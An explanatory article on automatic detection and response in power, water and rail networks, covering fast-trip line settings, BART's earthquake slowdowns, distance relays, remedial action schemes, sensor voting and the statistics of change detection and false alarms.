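# Automatic detection and response in power, water and transport networks, with and without human interpretation

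## What is automatic detection and response in power, water and transport networks?

In automatic detection and response, equipment on a power, water or transport network detects an event and makes a physical change before anyone has looked at the signal. It might open a breaker, close a valve or slow a train.

To prevent wildfires, a utility in dry country can switch on sensitive "fast-trip" settings for its power lines. If a tree branch then falls against a line, equipment on the line detects the disturbance and cuts the power within one-tenth of a second, according to *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*, published by the state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). *New technology leads to quicker power cutoff time for hazards* (Larson, 2024) describes a tree hitting a line with these settings enabled near Scotts Creek, California. When the power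 goes off, nobody at the utility knows why, because an animal, a lightning strike or a car hitting a pole can have the same effect as a branch. The Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) says in *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* that its patrol crews sometimes cannot find the hazard at all.

### The parts of a system

A sensor measures something on the network, such as the current in a line or the pressure in a pipe. A controller sends a command when the measurement meets a set condition. An actuator carries out the command, such as the motor that turns a valve or the mechanism that pulls a breaker's contacts apart. On power lines, a device called a protection relay often serves as both sensor and controller. It measures current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault.

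Control room staff may be many miles from the sites they monitor. They see the network through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software and communication links that collect readings from those sites and send commands back. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists electricity distribution, water distribution, wastewater collection and rail among the uses of SCADA.

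Engineers call all of this equipment operational technology. NIST defines it as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Unlike an error in an office spreadsheet, which produces a wrong number, an error in this equipment's logic can move a valve or cut off a town's power.

Much operational technology runs continuously without a person approving each adjustment. In what NIST calls a "closed loop" system, the output feeds back into the input to hold some target, as when a pump keeps a tank at a constant level. Automatic response is narrower. It is an action that a system takes on the physical network, without prior human approval, because it has detected an event. The trigger is the detection system's decision that its condition for acting has been met.

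### Four ways to divide the work

Designers can split the work of detection and response between people and machines in four ways. A hypothetical burst water main illustrates the differences. A sensor on the main registers a sudden drop in pressure.

In the oldest arrangement, a person interprets the signal and acts. The reading appears on a screen, and an operator works out what could have caused it, perhaps calls a crew that was working nearby, then closes the valve remotely or sends somebody to close it. In advisory mode, the software does part of the interpreting. It shows a probable burst and recommends which valve to close, and the operator decides whether to close it. Under human confirmation, the system prepares the command, but the valve does not move until a person approves. Under automatic response, the controller closes the valve and the operator learns about it from an alarm.

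Advisory mode and human confirmation can look much the same to the operator. The more important difference is between human confirmation and automatic response. If nobody is at the desk, automatic response still closes the valve, while under any of the other arrangements the valve stays open and the street floods.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, make the same main distinction under different names. They call human confirmation "human-in-the-loop". They divide automatic response into "human-on-the-loop", where a supervisor can interrupt it, and "human-out-of-the-loop", where no person takes part in routine operation. This division matters less for fast actions, because a supervisor has little time to interrupt them, and effectively none when a breaker opens in a tenth of a second.

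Their remaining category, "human-in-command", is more useful for fast systems. People set the limits in advance and the machine acts within them. PG&E's settings work this way. Each day a team that includes meteorologists and data scientists checks the wildfire risk and decides where the settings should be on. The breaker then acts alone, but only in those places. A system can therefore be fully automatic from second to second and still be under human direction from day to day, so a claim that humans are "in control" of it should specify a timescale.

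GridOptions is a working example of advisory mode in electricity transmission. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool offers control-room staff several plans for relieving overloaded lines over the coming 24 hours, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves. Waiting for a person to decide does little harm because the problem is still hours away.

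A single system can also mix the arrangements. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers decide separately how far to automate each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. A control room may fully automate gathering information but leave the choice of action to people. The three researchers also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, as happened on the railway around San Francisco.

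### A train and an earthquake

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) has used data from an earthquake early warning system since 2012. BART's *Earthquake Safety* describes the process. More than a hundred seismic stations across Northern California send shaking data once per second. A BART server calculates the shaking's intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale, which grades an earthquake by its effects at a given place. If the intensity exceeds a fixed threshold of IV, the server signals the trains, and they begin slowing to 27 miles per hour without a person approving it.

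Staff become involved immediately afterwards. Most trains wait for at least five minutes in case a larger shock follows, while control-centre staff check the intensity, any alarms and any reports of damage. Train operators then move off at reduced speed and inspect the track by eye. Because the trains are slowed automatically, staff only have to decide when it is safe to speed them up again.

Latency is the time from the start of an event to the completed action, which is longer than the time the computer needs to decide. In the BART case, a train at 70 miles per hour takes about 20 seconds to slow to 27, so latency is 20 seconds or more even if the decision is instant. BART may have as much as 50 seconds of warning for a distant earthquake, so the train can finish slowing before the ground moves. There is no warning for an earthquake centred within the BART region, so the train is still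 braking during the shaking even though automation has removed the human delay.

Outside observers cannot always tell whether a machine or a person acted. *Magnitude 3.8 earthquake centered in Oakland shakes Northern California* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that BART reduced train speeds for safety inspections after the August 2026 earthquake and told riders to expect delays of about 20 minutes. The newspaper described the shaking in Oakland as "light", which corresponds to level IV, and BART's rule requires more than IV. A person may therefore have ordered the slowdown, but the article does not establish whether one did.

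### What a person adds

On the morning of 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) earthquake early warning system, sent out an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The system needs data from at least four sensors, spaced about 20 kilometres apart, before it issues an alert, partly because construction work and heavy trucks also shake the ground. This requirement did not prevent the false alert. Staff who monitor the system around the clock checked the data after the alert had gone out, judged the alert false and removed the event from the public pages, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*.

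SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reports that Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, suspected that a faulty power system at one monitoring station had caused the false alert. USGS's preliminary analysis, in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), points to a combination of issues. Either way, the duty staff could question whether the readings were right, which the alerting software had failed to do.

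In any network, human interpretation adds context. An operator may know that a crew is working on the line today or that a pressure gauge has read low since the spring, and can check one instrument against another. In joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, advise that staff learn to check a model's output against separate evidence, including voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses.

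All this takes time that the event may not allow. According to USGS, earthquake warnings give several seconds, and in favourable cases a minute or two. An operator who needs half a minute to read a screen and decide may therefore use up the whole warning. When a branch is on a power line, there is far less time than an operator needs.

In such cases, human interpretation comes after the automatic action. Once a Californian line has tripped, PG&E sends patrols by helicopter, truck or on foot, typically in daylight, and the crews must finish any repairs before power returns. Manual reset is the human work needed to bring a network back into service after an automatic response. It can take far longer than the action did. CPUC's *Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings* (2022) reports that the resulting outages last hours or days. The USGS could withdraw its false alert, whose listed deliveries all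 went to phones, by issuing a correction, but an open breaker has to stay open until the patrol is done.

### False triggers and missed events

A false trigger, such as the Nevada alert, occurs when the system triggers but the condition it is meant to detect is absent. A missed event is a real event that does not trigger the system, such as a leak in a water main that grows too slowly to cross the pressure threshold.

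A trigger is false only if the condition the system was built to detect did not occur, which is easy to overlook when reading statistics. PG&E leaves its settings on while its own crews work on a line in times of high fire risk, so a mishap during maintenance can cut the power. If the mishap produced a real electrical fault, the trigger was correct, even though a person on the spot might have judged that a fault with a crew standing next to it did not call for an outage. A low count of false triggers therefore shows that a system detects its condition reliably, but not that every action was worth taking.

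### What does the detecting

The word "AI" is a poor guide to how any of these systems work. CISA and ASD's ACSC apply it to simple rule-based automation, statistical models and machine learning. They also distinguish between the three, and which of them a system uses matters more than whether it is called AI.

Fixed logic consists of explicit rules written by engineers, such as opening a breaker when the current exceeds a set value for a set time. BART's threshold is an example, as are the control routines in most industrial controllers. Anyone who has the settings can work out why the system acted.

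Statistical detection describes normal behaviour mathematically and triggers when a reading departs far enough from it. A water company might calculate the usual night-time flow in a district and how much it varies, then treat a reading far outside that range as a burst. The method depends on the data following the assumed pattern, so even a public holiday can cause errors.

A trained model learns its behaviour from data rather than from written rules. It can handle relationships too complex to express as a formula. But it may become less accurate when conditions differ from those in its training data, and engineers may struggle to explain a particular decision.

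A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose and start actions. Developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same input can give different outputs, and the models can produce plausible but false information. The two agencies write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

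Fixed logic and statistical detection appear to run most automatic responses today, though the evidence for this is indirect. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe trained models in this field mainly as tools for predicting failures and alerting operators, although some modern controllers run small models locally. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call AI decision support in transmission control rooms "still in its infancy". Most of the record on how automatic responses succeed and fail therefore comes from systems that learned nothing from data, and it applies only partly to trained models.

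### Too late, or too soon

Automatic systems and human operators can both act too late on a real event, or act immediately on one they have misread. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish a similar pair of errors, omission (failing to act when action is due) and commission (acting inappropriately). Waiting for a person makes a late response more likely, but acting without one removes a chance to notice that the sensor is broken or that an apparent pipe burst is a fire crew opening a hydrant.

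Designers face the same choice when they set the automatic system, before they consider adding a human check. PG&E describes its line settings as a balance between cutting power quickly on a fault and not cutting it for a brief rise in load. With the same sensors and the same rule, a more sensitive setting misses fewer faults but cuts power for more of these brief rises. The best setting depends on how much damage a real fault does in each second of delay and how often the brief rises occur.

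## How does a system get from a sensor reading to an action?

A sensitivity setting is one part of the path from a sensor to a breaker or valve. A typical system measures something, filters the measurement, checks that the data are sound and compares the result with a condition. It then waits out a timer, combines the result with other sensors and checks that nothing forbids the action. After acting, it verifies that the equipment moved, and eventually resets. Fast systems skip some of these steps, and the order varies between designs.

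### Closing a river intake

A waterworks might draw river water by gravity through a two-kilometre pipe. A sensor at the river end would measure electrical conductivity, which rises when salts and some industrial wastes enter the water. A motor-driven valve at the works would be able to shut the pipe.

The controller averages the readings over, say, a minute, so that a passing air bubble has little effect. It rejects values outside the instrument's range and flags a value that has not changed for hours as a likely sensor failure. If the remaining readings exceed a limit, the controller starts a timer. If they fall back below the limit before the timer runs out, the controller resets the timer and leaves the valve open.

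When the timer runs out, the controller may require a second sensor to confirm the reading. It then checks the permissives, which are conditions that must hold before it may act, such as the town having enough treated water in storage to last through a closure. The motor runs only after these checks pass. A switch on the valve confirms that it has closed, a flow meter confirms that the water has stopped, and a person reopens the intake after testing a sample.

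Warsaw's waterworks monitors its water partly with mussels, which close their shells when the water is polluted. According to a fact check republished by B2BLocal, the alarm activates only if six of eight mussels stay closed for over four minutes with an average closure above 25%. This fixed rule combines a threshold, a timer and a vote among sensors. The mussels have never set off the alarm. If they did, staff would get a warning and the city's water would keep flowing.

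In the Polish city of Poznań, the response may be automatic. The Australian Water Association's *Polish city using mussels to monitor water quality* describes eight mussels at the Dębiec treatment plant and an automatic shutdown if four close at once. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the article relies partly on a popular science website and the same "four out of eight" figure appears in the false posts about Warsaw. Minneapolis clearly leaves the response to people. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Mussels flex to gauge river at Minneapolis waterworks* (2015) reports that sensors on the mussels alert city employees, who may then close the intake pipes.

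The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Online Water Quality Monitoring Primer* (2015), a guide for water utilities, treats surveillance and response as separate phases.

### Why the valve cannot close instantly

Water moving through a long pipe has a great deal of momentum. If a valve shuts at once, the water next to it stops and compresses, and a pressure wave runs back up the pipe, stopping the rest of the water as it goes. Engineers call this water hammer. Wolfram's *Water Hammer Pressure with Fast Closure* gives the size of the surge:

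pressure rise = density × wave speed × change in flow speed

The pressure wave travels more slowly in a pipe than in open water because the pipe walls stretch. In a worked example in COMSOL's *Water Hammer*, the speed falls from 1,481 to 1,037 metres per second. If the wave speed is rounded to 1,000 metres per second and the water's density is 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, stopping a flow of 1 metre per second adds 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 pascals, or 1 megapascal (MPa), to the pressure already in the pipe. This increase is about ten times atmospheric pressure and could burst an old main.

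The valve avoids the full surge if it takes longer to close than the wave takes to travel to the far end of the pipe and back. LMNO Engineering gives the wave's travel time as twice the pipe's length divided by the wave speed, which is 4 seconds for the two-kilometre pipe. With a slower closure, the returning wave relieves the pressure while the valve is still moving. The added pressure is then roughly inversely proportional to the closing time, so a 40-second closure would add about 0.1 MPa. Many valves cut most of the flow in the last part of their travel, so a careful designer would allow longer.

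This slowness does little harm if the sensor is far enough upstream of the valve, and moving the sensor upstream gains far more time than speeding up the controller. At 1 metre per second, polluted water takes about 33 minutes to get from the river to the valve. With a sensor at the river, a four-minute timer like Warsaw's and a 40-second closure, the valve shuts more than 28 minutes before the polluted water arrives. If the sensor were beside the valve, 240 metres of polluted water would pass before the valve started to close.

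### A relay that estimates distance

A short circuit on a power line leaves no such margin. A common device for detecting one is the distance relay, a protection relay that runs on fixed logic. It divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current to get the impedance, which is the line's opposition to alternating current, in ohms. Impedance grows with the length of the line, so the relay can use it to estimate how far away a fault is.

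GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Distance Relays* approximates a line's impedance as 0.8 ohms per mile, so a 50-mile line has an impedance of about 40 ohms. If the line normally runs at 80,000 volts to ground and carries 600 amps, the relay divides voltage by current and gets about 133 ohms, well above the line's 40. If a fault then lowers the voltage to 40,000 volts and raises the current to 2,000 amps, the relay gets 20 ohms, which puts the fault about 25 miles away.

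The relay's response depends on which of its zones the estimate falls in. GE Vernova gives the usual settings, applied here to a 50-mile line with another 50-mile line beyond it:

| Zone | Reach | Reach in the example | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80–90% of the relay's own line | 40–45 miles | None |
| 2 | The whole line and at least 20% of the next | 60 miles or more | 0.2–0.5 seconds |
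| 3 | Beyond the end of the longest adjoining line | Over 100 miles | 0.4–1.0 seconds |

The delays let the equipment nearest the fault act first. If a tree falls on the second line, that line's own relay should trip it at once, and the first relay's timer then resets. If the nearer relay or its breaker fails, the first relay cuts the power when its timer runs out. This stops the fault, though more customers may lose supply.

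Zone 1 stops short of the far end because small measurement errors could otherwise make the relay trip the line for a fault just beyond it. With both relays set to 80%, both trip immediately only for faults in the middle 60% of the line. For a fault in the last fifth at either end, the more distant relay trips only after its zone 2 timer expires, unless the nearer relay sends it a trip signal over a communication link.

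Several things can distort the estimate. An electric arc adds resistance, and more if wind stretches it, so the fault looks farther away than it is. A second source of current between the relay and the fault has the same effect. Suppose there are 20 ohms of line before the point where the second source joins and 20 ohms after it. If both sources supply equal current, the relay calculates 60 ohms instead of 40. A brief distortion of the current wave just after a fault begins can instead make the fault look nearer.

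GE Vernova advises setting the relay as if the second source were absent. When that source is present, the relay reaches too short a distance, which the company prefers to reaching too far. The designer accepts some slow or missed responses to avoid tripping a healthy line.

### What the timer can and cannot filter out

Besides calculating distance, the relay checks timing and current. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, set out the logic for simulations in *Generic Distance Relay Model for the Western Electricity Coordinating Council* (2013). Each zone has its own timer, which starts when the impedance enters the zone and resets when it leaves. The relay treats the condition as a fault only if the current also exceeds a set level.

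The current check guards against bad data. If a fuse blows in the circuit that supplies the voltage reading, the relay receives zero volts. Zero volts divided by 600 amps is zero ohms, the same result as for a short circuit right beside the relay. But the current is still at its normal level, so a properly chosen limit prevents the trip. The check does not prevent the trip if the load current itself exceeds the limit.

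A real fault beside the relay can also reduce the voltage to zero, and then the impedance is the same whether the fault is on the line ahead or in the substation behind. WECC therefore asks software developers to add a way to tell the two directions apart.

If a timer resets too easily, a fault near the edge of a zone can restart it repeatedly as the reading moves in and out of the zone. The manual for one commercial relay, *D90Plus Line Distance Protection System*, describes a short "dropout delay" that keeps the timer running through small oscillations in zones 2 to 5.

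Waiting filters out only brief conditions. After a large disturbance, generators in different places can speed up and slow down relative to one another, which sends surges of power back and forth. *Application of Settings*, a chapter of another relay manual, says that the impedance can stay inside a zone after the timer runs out during such a power swing, and recommends a separate function to block the trip.

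Heavy load can last even longer. If the voltage on the example line sags to 70,000 volts while the current climbs to 900 amps, the relay calculates about 78 ohms, which is inside zone 3 even though the line has no fault. A relay in Ohio tripped an overloaded line this way during the August 2003 blackout. Newer relays can avoid tripping on load by checking the timing between the voltage and current waves, which differs between load and a fault. GE Vernova's older, simpler rule is that no zone should ever reach far enough to operate on load.

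### Actions prepared in advance

A distance relay protects its own line, but losing that line may overload others or make a distant power station unstable. The remedy might be to shut down a generator a hundred miles away, and there is no time to work this out after the fault. Engineers therefore build remedial action schemes, which detect conditions that planners have identified in advance and automatically take a prepared action, such as disconnecting generators or customers. Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* counts 552 of these schemes in North America, 282 of them in the western region as of April 2016.

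The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, describes a simple case in *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023). A power station supplies a city over two lines, neither of which can carry the station's full output alone. If one line disconnects when output is high, the scheme has to cut generation before the other line overloads. When output is low, the remaining line can carry all the power, so there is no need to cut generation.

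Arming solves this problem. A scheme acts when the line opens only if it is already armed. In another of NERC's examples, the scheme arms when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 megawatts. Operators arm some schemes by hand, and others arm themselves from measurements. Both methods determine in advance whether a fault would require action, which is the slow step, so the controller only has to detect the fault and carry out the plan.

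The Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming has an automatic scheme that disconnects generation when certain faults occur. The station has four 530-megawatt units and sends most of their power west over three lines (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS*, 2009). *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (2021) explains that the scheme calculates an arming level for each credible type and location of fault, and adjusts it for equipment that is out of service. When a fault meets the conditions, the scheme operates in less than one cycle of the alternating current, which lasts about a sixtieth of a second.

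Miller and colleagues note that the scheme lets operators send more power through the existing lines. The scheme therefore has a commercial benefit as well as a safety purpose. But if it misses an event or otherwise fails while the lines are carrying the extra power, the disturbance is worse than it would have been with no scheme and a lower limit on the flow.

NERC separates event-based schemes, which act on a specific contingency such as the loss of a named line, from condition-based schemes, which can act on a measured state of the network whatever caused it. An event-based scheme can be very fast, but planners cannot foresee every event, and the scheme will not respond to one they have not studied.

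### Voting between sensors

Engineers divide the reliability of these systems into dependability, the likelihood that a system acts when it should, and security, the likelihood that it does not act when it should not. A second sensor can improve either one, depending on how the controller combines the two sensors' readings.

Under two-out-of-three voting, the system acts only when at least two of three sensors trigger. If each sensor has a 1% chance of a false trigger on a given occasion, and their faults are independent, the chance that any given pair triggers falsely together is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. There are three possible pairs, so the system's chance of a false trigger is about 3 × 0.0001, or 0.03%.

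Real sensors share some faults, because they may draw water through the same blocked sampling pipe or run on the same failing power supply. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's faults come from a cause that affects all three at once. This shared cause has a 0.1% chance of producing a false trigger, and voting cannot stop it because all three sensors give the same false reading. Each sensor's remaining 0.9% chance of a fault adds about 3 × 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.02%. The total is about 0.12%, four times the earlier figure, and most of it comes from the shared cause.

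The same arithmetic applies to misses if each sensor also has a 1% chance of missing a real event. The figures in brackets assume that a tenth of the faults are shared.

| Arrangement | False trigger | Missed event |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% (1%) | 1% (1%) |
| One out of two | 1.99% (1.89%) | 0.01% (0.11%) |
| Two out of two | 0.01% (0.11%) | 1.99% (1.89%) |
| Two out of three | 0.03% (0.12%) | 0.03% (0.12%) |

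One-out-of-two suits a hazard where a missed event would be much worse than a false trigger, and two-out-of-two suits the reverse. A third sensor reduces both errors, so two-out-of-three is attractive where the equipment is affordable. A fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind on the same sampling pipe would help very little, because the 0.1% shared fault would remain. A different kind of sensor on its own pipe should help more.

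NERC accepts voting as a protection against false operation and advises designers to supply duplicate schemes from separately protected circuits. Jim Bridger has two complete systems with three controllers in each. However, voting is less reliable when the voters are not independent of each other. ShakeAlert's four-sensor requirement is also a kind of vote, and it did not prevent the Nevada alert.

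Voting also does not guarantee that a single failure is harmless. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that shut down when one of its three controllers failed, despite two-out-of-three voting. The case illustrates the difference between fault tolerance, which keeps a machine running through a failure, and fail-safe behaviour, which puts it into a safe state. Designers have to choose between the two for each kind of failure.

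### After the command

A breaker can fail to open after a trip command, and NERC lists several ways to check that it has opened. Small switches inside the breaker move with its main contacts, and the current in the line should fall almost to zero. Current in the coil that releases the breaker gives an earlier indication, but it stops once the breaker opens, so engineers usually combine it with another signal. If the breaker sticks, a backup timer can trip every other breaker connected to the same point in the substation. GE Vernova calls this a practical compromise because it assumes that the breaker has failed and the relay has not.

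Resetting can be automatic too. In WECC's model, the relay can close the breaker again a set time after a zone 1 fault. This works for a lightning strike, whose arc goes out once the power is off, but not for a fallen tree.

For lasting faults on local distribution lines, some utilities use software that locates the fault, opens switches on either side of it and reconnects customers outside that section through neighbouring lines. Before reconnecting them, the software checks that those lines have enough spare capacity and acceptable voltage. *Considerations for Automatic Outage Restoration in Distribution Systems With Distributed Energy Resources* (Hauber, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) shows how rooftop solar panels and other local generators can make this check unreliable. The software usually relies on the flow measured before the outage, which is smaller than the load if local generators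 were supplying part of it.

Substations can have to supply much more power after a restoration than they did before the fault. The researchers tested a model network with 63 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of installed load and 22 MVA of local generation. In their scenarios, customers used 60% of the installed load, about 38 MVA, while the generators ran at full output, so the substations supplied only about 16 MVA before the fault, ignoring losses. When the power returns, customers need 38 MVA again, but the generators have disconnected. Under the standard's default settings, the generators wait 5 minutes and then take another 5 to reach full output, while the software restores power within seconds to a few minutes. The neighbouring line can therefore overload even if the permissive check passes, because the check uses the old measurement.

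Separate meters for load and generation would fix the problem, as Hauber and colleagues point out, but they add considerable cost. Planning for the full load instead avoids overloads but may leave some customers without power when they could safely have had it.

### Small steps and bounded harm

Designers can also reduce the harm from errors by making the action smaller. BART slows its trains instead of stopping them, so a false trigger delays passengers by minutes. A valve can close most of the way, then wait for a second reading before closing fully. The standard that Hauber and colleagues discuss requires most local generators to raise their output in steps of no more than 20% of capacity when they reconnect. Large generators may skip these steps if they add a random delay of up to 1,000 seconds, so that they don't all reconnect at once.

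A power station is harder to disconnect gently, so NERC limits the damage a false action may cause. If a single faulty component makes a remedial action scheme operate by mistake, the grid must remain stable, without cascading outages, and line loadings and voltages must stay within their limits. NERC exempts "limited impact" schemes because a reviewer must already have established that their errors cannot cause or contribute to cascading outages or instability.

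This limit conflicts with dependability. A scheme can tolerate a failed component by arming more load or generation than the situation requires, so that enough still disconnects if one part does not respond. But if the scheme operates by mistake, it disconnects the surplus too. Demand also changes after engineers complete their studies. A scheme that disconnects a particular district will shed more power as demand there grows, until a false operation would break the limits it once satisfied. NERC requires a new evaluation at least every five years.

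### When data are lost

A controller that stops receiving data can hold its position, act as if the hazard were present or hand the decision to a person. NERC tells designers of remedial action schemes to ensure that a lost or noisy communication channel does not cause a false operation. In railway signalling, a failed track circuit traditionally shows the track as occupied so that trains stop. The approaches differ because a stationary train is usually safe, while a power station that disconnects unnecessarily disturbs the grid. For the river intake, the right choice could change from hour to hour, depending on how much water is in storage.

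A scheme that does nothing when it loses its data is also dangerous, because from outside it looks the same as one that has had no reason to act. NERC therefore wants control rooms to see whether each scheme is in service and able to operate. It also requires functional tests at least every six years, or every twelve for limited-impact schemes, to find hidden failures. When a scheme is defective, grid operators may have to restrict how the network runs until the scheme's owner repairs it. At a plant like Jim Bridger, that could mean sending out less power.

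## When is it worth acting without waiting for a person?

Whether an automatic response is worth losing a human check depends on how quickly the system can detect an event without constant false triggers, how many of its triggers are real, and how much harm waiting for a person would do.

### Speed against false triggers

Suppose the conductivity sensor at the river intake takes one reading a second. Clean water averages 500 microsiemens per centimetre, with a standard deviation of 20, and a discharge upstream raises the average to 520. One reading of 520 is weak evidence of a discharge, because about one clean-water reading in six is at least that high, but thirty readings that average 520 are strong evidence.

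In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up weak evidence of this kind. The controller keeps a running total. After each reading, it adds the logarithm of how many times more likely that reading is in polluted water than in clean water. If the readings follow a bell curve, it adds (reading − 510) ÷ 20, so a reading of 530 adds 1 and a reading of 500 subtracts 0.5. If the total would fall below zero, the controller sets it to zero. When the total reaches a threshold, the system triggers.

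In clean water the total falls by 0.5 per reading on average, but it is reset to zero whenever it goes negative, so it stays near zero. In polluted water it rises by 0.5 per reading. Without the reset, a month of clean water would leave the total so far below zero that it would take a month of polluted water to bring it back.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) applies the test to a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in a plot of the readings. With a threshold of 2, the test triggers 60 readings after the shift begins. A threshold of 1 would be faster, but it causes a false trigger at reading 112, long before the shift at reading 500. The 60-reading delay was lucky, because the average delay with a threshold of 2 would be over 200 readings (author's calculation).

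Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how much delay a designer must accept when false triggers are rare:

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false triggers) ÷ D

Both times are counted in readings, and ln is the natural logarithm. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different abnormal readings are from normal ones. It equals the average amount each reading adds to the total once the event has begun. For two bell curves of equal width, D is half the square of the shift between them, measured in standard deviations, so a shift of one standard deviation gives D = 0.5.

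The formula follows from how the test works. Setting the threshold to ln(mean time between false triggers) keeps false triggers at least that mean time apart on average. The total climbs by D per reading, so it reaches the threshold after about ln(mean time) ÷ D readings. Suppose a system takes one reading a second and triggers falsely once a month, which is about 2.6 million seconds. The logarithm of 2.6 million is 14.8, so if D is 0.5, the system needs about 14.8 ÷ 0.5, or 30, seconds to detect the event. If it triggers falsely only once a year, it needs about 35 seconds.

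The author's own calculations from the formula, again with one reading a second, give these delays:

| Shift in the readings | One false trigger a day | One a month | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 91 seconds | 118 seconds | 138 seconds |
| One standard deviation | 23 seconds | 30 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Two standard deviations | 6 seconds | 7 seconds | 9 seconds |

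In the middle row, reducing false triggers from one a month to one a year adds only five seconds to the delay, while halving the shift quadruples it. A less noisy or better-placed sensor therefore helps much more than fine adjustments to the threshold.

More sophisticated software would not shorten the delay much either. Lorden proved that no other test can have a substantially shorter delay than CUSUM when false triggers are rare. He measured the delay for an event that begins at the worst possible moment and after the least helpful readings, such as when CUSUM's total has just returned to zero. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly the best test by this measure, however common or rare false triggers are (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

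A large shift can be detected without a running total. The Shewhart chart, an older method, compares each reading separately with a limit. To keep false alarms to one a month, the limit must be set about 4.9 standard deviations above normal. A shift of five standard deviations puts about half of all readings over this limit, so the system detects it in about two seconds. After a shift of one standard deviation, readings exceed the limit so rarely that detection takes almost seven hours on average, compared with 30 seconds for CUSUM (author's calculations). A plain limit is therefore adequate for a short circuit, which changes the current enormously, but a poor choice for a slow leak.

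Some responses have a fixed deadline. A valve must close before polluted water arrives, and a train must slow before the ground moves. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, considers this reverse problem, fixing the delay and minimising false alarms. With D = 0.5 and one reading a second, every extra ten seconds before the deadline makes false triggers about 150 times rarer (author's calculation).

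### When the readings mislead the test

Lorden's formula relies on two assumptions that may not hold on a real network: that the readings are independent of one another, and that the designer knows their distribution in both normal and abnormal conditions.

If each random disturbance in the river lasts ten seconds, ten readings in a row move together. A single disturbance of two standard deviations then adds 10 × (2 − 0.5) = 15 to the total, enough by itself to cross the threshold of 14.8. About one disturbance in 44 is at least that large, so a system designed for one false trigger a month would have one about every seven minutes (author's calculation).

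Xie and colleagues mention that readings from river contamination sensors tend to be correlated in both space and time. A version of CUSUM can allow for this by judging each reading against the readings before it, but engineers must first know how the readings depend on each other.

The size of the event may also be unknown. The controller can calculate the total for every plausible size and use the one that fits best, but it then usually has to go back over old readings each time instead of updating a single number. After a power line disconnects, the readings can pass through several phases as the generators react, so they don't follow a single "abnormal" pattern.

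A sensor fault is harder to fix. If the conductivity sensor drifts upwards by 20 units, its readings look the same as those from polluted water, and the system triggers about 30 seconds later. Raising the threshold to the yearly setting delays this false trigger by only five seconds. If the sensor drifts this way three times a year, it will cause at least three false triggers a year at either setting. The designer needs to know how much readings from polluted water differ from those of a faulty sensor, and they may not differ at all. D doesn't measure this, because it compares polluted water with clean water.

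Shared faults limit the benefit of extra sensors here, as they do in voting. With three independent sensors that each shift by one standard deviation, D rises to 1.5 and the delay falls to about 10 seconds. But if all three share a failing power supply that pushes their readings up, the controller counts one fault as three separate pieces of evidence and triggers falsely, also in about 10 seconds (author's calculation).

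### Why most triggers can be false

Suppose a system checks for an event once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. It triggers wrongly on 0.01% of those checks and detects 99% of real events, which happen twice a year. It will trigger falsely about 53 times a year and correctly about twice, so under 4% of its triggers are real (author's calculation). A supplier could still truthfully advertise that the system is right on 99.99% of normal checks.

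Ignoring how rarely the real event happens is known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson examined it in software that watches computer systems for attackers, and concluded that the false-positive rate limits how useful such software can be. It is also the limit in the example above, where detecting every real event instead of 99% of them still leaves the share of real triggers under 4%, while halving the false-positive rate almost doubles that share, to 7%.

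Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when attacks are not extremely rare. In a lecture example from UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, attacks make up 1% of network traffic and the detector is 90% accurate, yet about 92% of its alarms are false.

The obvious way to reduce false positives is to check again before acting. If the system must trigger on two consecutive checks, and the errors on those checks are independent, more than 99% of its actions will be responses to real events. But the errors may not be independent, since a blocked sampling pipe is usually still blocked a minute later. If one false positive in ten lasts into the next check, only about 27% of the actions will be responses to real events (author's calculation). The second check still helps a great deal, though it delays the response by a minute.

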